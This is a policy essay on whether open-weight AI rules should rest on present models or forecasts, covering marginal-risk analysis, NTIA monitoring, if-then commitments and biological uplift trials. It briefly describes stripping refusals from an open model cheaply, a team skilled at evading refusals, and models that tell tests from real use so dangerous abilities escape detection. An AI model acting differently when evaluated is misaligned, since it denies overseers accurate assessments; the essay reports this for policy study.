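# Should open-weight AI policy judge risk by today's models or anticipated future ones?

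## What open weights are and why the timing of policy is disputed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition using its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text, until those probabilities become useful. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but the resulting weights fit in a set of files. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

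People use a closed model through a chat window, and programs use it through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on the developer's servers, which send back only the answer. The developer can log requests, filter answers, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls over anyone who runs a copy elsewhere.

"Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open-source", though politicians and executives often treat the two as synonyms. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. For questions about misuse, the weights matter most. Licence terms matter less because developers can rarely enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military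 purposes, which the licence prohibited.

### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that separate open models from closed ones. The most obvious is broader access, which helps smaller firms compete with the few companies that can afford to train a large model. Developers sometimes try to limit who may download the weights. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the weights spread anyway.

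Users can also customise an open model far more freely than a closed one, for instance to make it work better in a particular language. The same freedom lets anyone with the weights undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Hospitals and banks tend to value open-weight models for local use, since they can run a model on their own machines without sending a patient's or client's data to another company. The hardware required depends on the model. Meta reports that two Apple desktop computers can hold all of Muse Spark Open, while Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to operate at full capacity. That is a real barrier to a lone amateur, but much less of one to a government or anyone who can rent cloud servers.

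Open weights also cannot be recalled once released. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a model, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. If the release turns out to be a dangerous mistake, the developer cannot undo it. The same permanence helps scientists, who can rerun an experiment on the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

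Weak monitoring makes such a mistake harder to notice. By default, the developer cannot see how people use an open model, so it cannot spot a user who is preparing an attack. Companies that host open models for others can do some of this monitoring, but they cannot see what happens with a copy on a private machine.

None of this settles whether open models do more harm than good. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by closed models and other existing tools.

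### The timing problem

A government that wants to keep a model's weights out of circulation has to act before their release, but much of the evidence that would justify acting appears only after it.

Part of the reason is that criminals cannot misuse a model they do not have. A model's abilities also keep changing after release. Users train it further, connect it to other software and find better ways of prompting it, which may bring out skills the developer never measured. The developer of a closed model faces the same surprises but can respond by tightening a filter or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control at release, when it knows least about what the model can do.

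Özcan and colleagues argue that without testing in advance, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They conclude that the absence of catastrophe so far should not count as evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, because years of wide use without serious harm are surely some evidence about the models people were using, though weak evidence about much stronger ones.

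A precautionary restriction limits the release of a class of models before anyone has shown that the class causes harm. The argument for it is that a government can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot reverse a mistaken release. However, lifting a restriction does not undo all of its effects, such as the research it prevented and the market power that closed developers gained in the meantime. And if a developer in another country publishes an equivalent model, the restriction has only delayed the availability of such models.

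OpenAI faced this problem as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published only a much smaller version at first, citing the danger of malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps while it and outside researchers watched for misuse. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who favour waiting can cite GPT-2 as a case where the feared harm was limited. The staged release also gave OpenAI nine months to gather evidence before an irreversible step, although the replica cut that period short.

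### Three things a policy can judge by

Policymakers who must decide before the evidence is complete can look at today's open models, today's closed models, or forecasts of models not yet built. Much of the dispute over openness is about which of these policymakers should rely on.

The evidence is strongest for open models that already exist, because testers can download one, remove its safeguards and measure what it does. Webster cites a joint British and American analysis from July 2026 that rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capability. Such a result is direct evidence of whether a past release was a mistake, but it comes too late to stop that release and doesn't directly measure the next model.

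If closed models usually gain abilities before open ones do, testing today's closed models can help predict what open-weight models will be able to do later. Governments already reason this way to some extent. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the abilities of Mythos, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, made officials in Beijing worry about cyberattacks. The prediction depends on how long open models take to catch up and whether they catch up in the ability that matters, since an open model might match a closed one at writing software but still trail it in biology.

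Forecasts give the most warning but are based on the least measurement. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more computing than any publicly known model had used at the time. The order used the amount of computing as a proxy for abilities that no one could yet test. Özcan and colleagues also rely on forecasts, citing a broad expert consensus that future models will very likely give people of average expertise significant help with tasks ranging from creating pathogens to automating cyberattacks. Such a forecast can be right that models will gain these abilities but wrong by years about when, and the date is most of what matters for a rule on releases.

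### Who stands where

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but have since disagreed about how much weight to give future AI systems. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has also warned that if regulation eliminated open models, a few companies would control what people see and read.

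Bengio and Hinton argue from the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science*, they and their co-authors urged governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. Hinton has likened releasing the weights of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the American electronics chain. Bengio took a milder position in a July 2024 essay answering critics of AI safety. He accepted the benefits of openness for then-current models but objected to leaving the decision about openness to companies once models become dangerous. He and LeCun therefore disagreed less about the models of 2024 than their public quarrel suggests.

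Meta's position has changed more than once. In April 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing weights if some qualitative change in capability made release irresponsible. That July, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he proposed asking whether a model helps people do more harm than a search engine would, which is a test of present models. By July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta did not release the weights of the first Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, though Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to open future versions.

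Four months later Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness. His *The Future is for Everyone* made "balance of power" the foundation of safety, and on the same day Meta published the weights of its small Muse Glimmer models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that he also opposed restricting access to foreign open models. She read the shift partly as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals'. On that reading, Meta's changes of position were not purely a matter of safety philosophy. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Its licence has limited commercial terms, and Meta released it after finding that it met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve such criteria. A company that tests each model against a capability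 threshold (a level of measured ability that triggers a safeguard agreed in advance) has accepted that some future model might fail.

OpenAI moved in roughly the opposite direction. After GPT-2, it offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020 and kept its later flagship language models closed. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after testing how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger one. It still keeps its strongest models closed, but CEPA, a Washington policy institute, reports that it has since added its name to an industry letter against a ban on open weights.

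The organisations most closely associated with openness support it less absolutely than their reputation suggests. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement in October 2023. Its signatories, including LeCun, called openness an antidote to harm from AI but conceded that malicious people can abuse open models. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan in June 2022 because the model had been trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has published its own models since 2021, worked with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 on filtering dangerous biology out of training data so that the released weights would contain less of it.

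Some venture capitalists reject forecasts as a basis for law. Marc Andreessen, an AI investor and co-founder of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2023 that governments should let open-source AI spread freely, and in a manifesto that October he called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". Another venture capitalist, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, disagreed with him publicly in March 2024, asking whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

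Competition authorities focus on how open weights affect market power, and mostly see the effect as good. In September 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority made a lasting mix of open and closed business models one of its guiding principles for the industry. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in July 2024 that open-weight models could lower costs and widen choice. A year earlier, they had warned of firms that go "open first, closed later", using openness to attract customers and then locking them in. Competition authorities are not responsible for weighing those gains against the risk of a biological or cyber attack.

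Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the best American open model by a wide margin but ranked it behind its Chinese competitors. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese companies are nonetheless divided over whether to release their models openly. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had a closed flagship in 2024 and switched to open models after seeing how famous its rival DeepSeek became by releasing R1. Its product director said it also switched because American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese firm. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API.

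The Chinese government's view is harder to determine. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day President Xi Jinping gave a speech that Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, called his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", though some observers noticed only his support for open source. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that news had broken nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most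 advanced models. The options included a bar on public release.

Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang see officials converging on a tiered system in which basic models circulate freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models stay in China, though they concede that this is still only a discussion among legal scholars and in party media. Webster's reading fits the evidence somewhat better. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simplified licensing for open-source exports. AsiaOne reported that the controls would not apply to technology that developers have already released as open source.

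## The arguments for waiting, for acting early and for monitoring

People who want governments to wait for evidence usually mean evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The analyst:

1. names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. describes the risk that exists without open models
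3. describes the defences that exist without open models
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. asks how easily society could defend itself against the addition
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

The second and third steps show that some alarming findings are less serious than they look. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts, and a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

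### Two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the automated discovery of software flaws. The attackers, who might be lone hackers, small groups or states, already had automated tools for finding flaws. They also had an advantage because they needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. Defenders had layered security and paid outsiders to report bugs. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. It was also unclear that closed models were much safer, because honest security staff look for flaws too, and a developer monitoring its users may struggle to distinguish them from attackers. Defenders could also use language models, for instance to extend existing bug-hunting tools. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low.

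By contrast, the researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. But users could fine-tune open image models (train them further) on pictures of a particular person, after which someone with no skill could produce images of that person. There were already documented victims. Developers of closed models could enforce some limits, but users of open models could easily get round such limits. Many of the open models ran on a phone or laptop, so the researchers thought it was generally no longer feasible to stop them spreading. They recommended targeting the specially tailored models and the images instead.

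This second example is a problem for the argument for waiting, because the method produced a clear answer only after people had been hurt and the models could no longer be recalled.

The first example has a different weakness, which the sixth step reveals. Its low rating depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Mythos, the closed Anthropic model that worried officials in Beijing, is a good reason to doubt the last assumption. The rating describes early 2024, so it isn't a reason to think the risk from 2026 models is low.

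The sixth step also extends the framework beyond present models. Kapoor and colleagues expected forecasts of better abilities or cheaper computing to affect an assessment. Their case for waiting comes from their advice that policymakers consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk, which means that people who want a restriction have to produce the evidence.

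In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk. The incomplete studies are not evidence that open models are safe, either.

The researchers also excluded risks that nobody has yet thought of, and they did not weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers. A government deciding whether to permit a release would need to consider those risks and benefits too, so even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide.

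### The case for acting before harm appears

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), one of the seven studies, was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. It accepts that openness had done more good than harm until then, but argues that some models likely to arrive in the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It says developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least at first.

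Irreversibility is only part of the argument, because most irreversible decisions are harmless. Seger and colleagues also needed a reason to expect the harm to grow. They first considered the objection that openness tends to help defenders in ordinary software. Attackers would probably have found a published flaw anyway, and the patch is usually quick to write, fixes the problem completely and installs automatically. A flaw in an AI model is harder to trace, and the fix is often partial. Safety updates also tend to remove abilities, so users who want those abilities have a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues concluded that openness favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, though they called their assessment of the overall balance tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

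They also estimated that Meta had spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training its largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could then run on rented chips for about $4 an hour. High training costs therefore do little to keep malicious users from running a published model.

The evidence about timing was thinner. Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's 2023 judgement that the help its models could give someone misusing biology was "likely small today" but might become real within two to three years. That forecast has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments requested after a 2023 summit, found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than tests showing that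 the models do give such help.

Seger and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much they are predicting. In their main text, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough for some extreme risks, but in a footnote they say they make no prediction about how risky that generation will be. These statements can both be true if the assumption is a basis for planning, as when a city plans for floods, but the assumption is a weak basis for banning a particular model.

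This may be why much of the paper concerns alternatives to a ban. A developer can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also offer structured access, which gives particular people the access their work requires, such as an API with extra features for researchers or a download for vetted organisations. Either approach lets the developer change its mind later. But the developer also chooses who gets access, and it may prefer friendly critics. Seger and colleagues proposed that an independent body make those choices. They acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

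### Small increases and a rising baseline

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the cumulative risk, even when the measurements are good. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues repeated the objection in the second edition, arguing that every release may look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

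Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each new open model adds one percentage point. A regulator that blocks only releases adding two points or more would approve every model, because it compares each one with a baseline that includes the models it has already approved. After ten releases, the attacker's chance of success would have risen to 11%.

A government needs to know both how much risk the latest model adds and how much the total has risen since a fixed date. The first figure shows what blocking the model would achieve, and the second shows whether society's defences are keeping up. The total alone can mislead. If nine similar models are already in circulation and each release adds one point of risk, blocking the tenth prevents one point, not ten. The total need not rise with every release, because better defences can offset some of the increases.

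### Strengthening defences instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk framework, have since made a broader case against limiting the spread of models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends that the main approach to catastrophic risks be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so they think it makes more sense to strengthen the defences that protect the recipient.

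A follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads protection across many places.

This argument is persuasive for fraud and much of cybersecurity, where defenders can learn from an attack and repair the damage, but less so for a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They also found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The follow-up essay concedes that governments have been reluctant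 to invest in resilience, and warns that without such investment they may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

The two camps disagree less here than they seem to. Seger and colleagues wrote that a model too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish as defences improve. Delaying a release is one way to gain time to build those defences, but it helps only if someone builds them.

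### The NTIA's answer: monitor and prepare

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to recommend a policy on open weights. The task went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which invited public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

The commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right test, but they emphasised different things. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, organised a joint letter asking the government to protect openness and base its policy on evidence of marginal risk. OpenAI stressed the value of keeping control, telling the agency that it had cut off state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done had it published the weights. Footnotes in NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter cite two further submissions.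 In one, RAND, a research organisation, described APIs as the most common form of structured access. In the other, CDT discussed whether restrictions on weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, July 2024) considered restricting weights, promoting openness and monitoring the risks, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools from criminals and rival states, but they would also hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad. The risk would remain if other countries did not adopt similar restrictions.

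NTIA recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. For each danger, officials would keep a "risk case" with one or more indicators, a threshold for each and a set of possible responses. An appendix gives the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. The two indicators are how much education the person needs to succeed with the model's help and how easily they can get the materials.

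| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | No action | No action |

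*A: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. B: restrict specific materials. C: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API.*

NTIA meant the grid as an illustration, not a proposal for actual thresholds. Still, it shows how a government could prepare for models that do not yet exist without having to predict when they will arrive. It also accommodates the resilience argument, since restricting a chemical may work better than restricting a model.

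NTIA proposed using closed models as "leading indicators" of what open models could later do, to get warning before a release. The government would test the strongest closed models and track how quickly open ones were catching up. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway".

Officials can use only part of the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If the open model takes twelve months, but officials need three months to notice the ability and another ten to write a rule, the rule comes a month late. If an open model gains the ability first, officials have no lead time. NTIA expected open models to follow "within months or years", a range too wide to plan around, so the case for monitoring depends heavily on later measurements of the gap.

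Monitoring depends even more on the government being able to do the work. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. The government would need technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, as well as information that companies might not want to disclose, and without them it would in effect just be waiting.

NTIA's approach has two other weaknesses. First, it counts only the risk that a future model adds to that of open models already released, so it has the rising-baseline problem described above. NTIA did say that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, but the grid does not track the total risk as releases accumulate. Second, NTIA followed the executive order in concentrating on models with at least ten billion parameters, while acknowledging that people make non-consensual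 sexual images with much smaller ones. The danger with the clearest evidence of marginal risk therefore came mostly from models outside its main focus.

### Fixing the response in advance

NTIA's grid lists options that officials "may or may not decide to recommend". Two months later, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a firmer arrangement in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, specified protections must be in place if a model gains a specified ability, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. A sceptic gives up little by signing, because a commitment whose condition is never met requires almost nothing beyond the testing.

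For a closed model, the "then" in an if-then commitment might be a better filter or tighter security against theft. Developers of open-weight models have fewer choices, since users can remove most protections after release. To make a serious commitment, these developers will often have to promise to withhold the weights if the condition is met.

At least one developer of open models has accepted this in principle. The Chinese company Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone one. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should enter a more dangerous zone at a lower level of ability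 than a closed model, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. Developers should therefore test what a skilled attacker could turn the model into, as well as the version they plan to publish. The framework also asks them to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold, which partly answers the boiling-frog objection.

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 shows what a yellow-zone release might look like. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

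Such a commitment is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Loose wording can also weaken the commitment. Tse and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by "holistic judgment", including how well society could cope with the harm. That is sensible, but it gives a company room to decide that its model is still in the yellow zone when withholding the weights would be expensive.

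## What controlled studies of biological misuse have found

A threshold in an if-then commitment is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. For biological weapons, the most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. One group can use a model and the internet, and the control group has only the internet. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who used the model.

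The result means little without the control group, which supplies the baseline that the marginal-risk framework requires. If volunteers with a model answer seven out of ten dangerous questions, but people with only a search engine also answer seven, the model has added nothing. Random assignment matters too, because otherwise the more skilled or determined volunteers might mostly end up in one group.

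### The early studies

One of the first experiments had no such control. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) used an open model to argue about future ones. They asked 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to biology graduate students, to pose as terrorists seeking a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Participants questioned both Meta's own Llama 2 chat model, which almost always refused openly malicious requests, and a copy that outside developers had altered to remove its refusals, which nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close.

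The experiment showed that the safeguards on an open model offer little protection, since altering the model had cost about $200. But every participant had both versions and could also search the web, so the experiment couldn't measure what the model added to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that a sufficiently skilled person could already map out several routes to the virus from public sources. Extrapolating to future models, they expected them to be more capable and make fewer mistakes, and argued that publishing the weights would then spread the ability to obtain such agents, however good the original safeguards were. Models have since improved, but that alone does not show how much more useful they are to an attacker than the internet.

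Two studies in early 2024 included control groups that had only the internet. In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe asking 12 teams of three to plan an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a plan needed to do well on both. A plan that scored 9 and 1 would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

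The teams with models averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52. The difference was far from statistically significant. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to work.

An extra team of people skilled at getting around refusals achieved the highest score, 5.24, though fewer experts graded its plan. Judging from its chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded mainly by reading academic papers. Other teams complained that their model refused so many questions that they went back to Google. The result therefore applies to safeguarded models from summer 2023 and is weak evidence about an open model without refusals.

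OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a special version that did not refuse, which may partly explain their larger gain.

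A finding of "no significant uplift" does not mean there was no uplift, because small studies can miss real effects. OpenAI said its sample could detect only very large effects, and the RAND study had only four internet-only teams. Both studies also assessed only participants' written work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025 the models were much better at biology. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work successfully.

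*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to AI models affected the laboratory work of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the extra filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. Three core tasks represented the main steps of making a virus.

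The table gives the main results. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
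| Success on a typical task, combined estimate | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The headline result rests on only nine people who completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. Its uncertainty interval ranges from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the tasks proved much harder. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

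The secondary results favour the models slightly. Participants with models reached the cell-growing goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The combined estimate gives about an 86% probability of some benefit on a typical task. The researchers devised that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the estimate's upper limit of 2.62 makes a fivefold or tenfold effect look unlikely for these models and these users.

 

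The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because better tools or more practised users could get more out of the same models.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

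These results seem at odds with models' performance on written tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on biology questions and on troubleshooting experiments. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a test of specialised virology troubleshooting on which the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own expertise. They add that such a score does not establish that a model can take an experiment from start to finish.

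Novices can also do well with models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

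That study has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and everyone knew which condition they were in. But its participants used models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain is therefore more likely due to the kind of work than to the models.

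Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong, what to ask or whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, which suggests that the novices got less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so using a model more may not be enough.

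Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill usually learned by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Real experiments also produce messy evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test based on raw experimental data because the tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work.

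Some biosecurity researchers think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. But very few participants completed the core tasks, which is evidence against their view.

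### What an old null result shows about new models

The laboratory result would remain informative for longer if participants were held back mainly by poor manual skill than if they were held back by bad advice from the models. A better model could correct the advice, but a model that knows more biology would do little to make up for poor manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The reanalysis found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that participants with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so at least one cause of the null result has weakened.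 That does not prove that a beginner using a 2026 model would succeed, because they may still fail to apply better advice correctly.

Before the trial's results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. They were wrong about both how much the models would help and how hard the tasks were for everyone. A government that had restricted open models based on that forecast would have overestimated the danger from mid-2025 models. Laboratory success is only one of the things an attacker needs, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

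A policy that requires a completed laboratory trial also has a drawback, because it will always rely on evidence about models that are at least several months old. In this study, the laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models.

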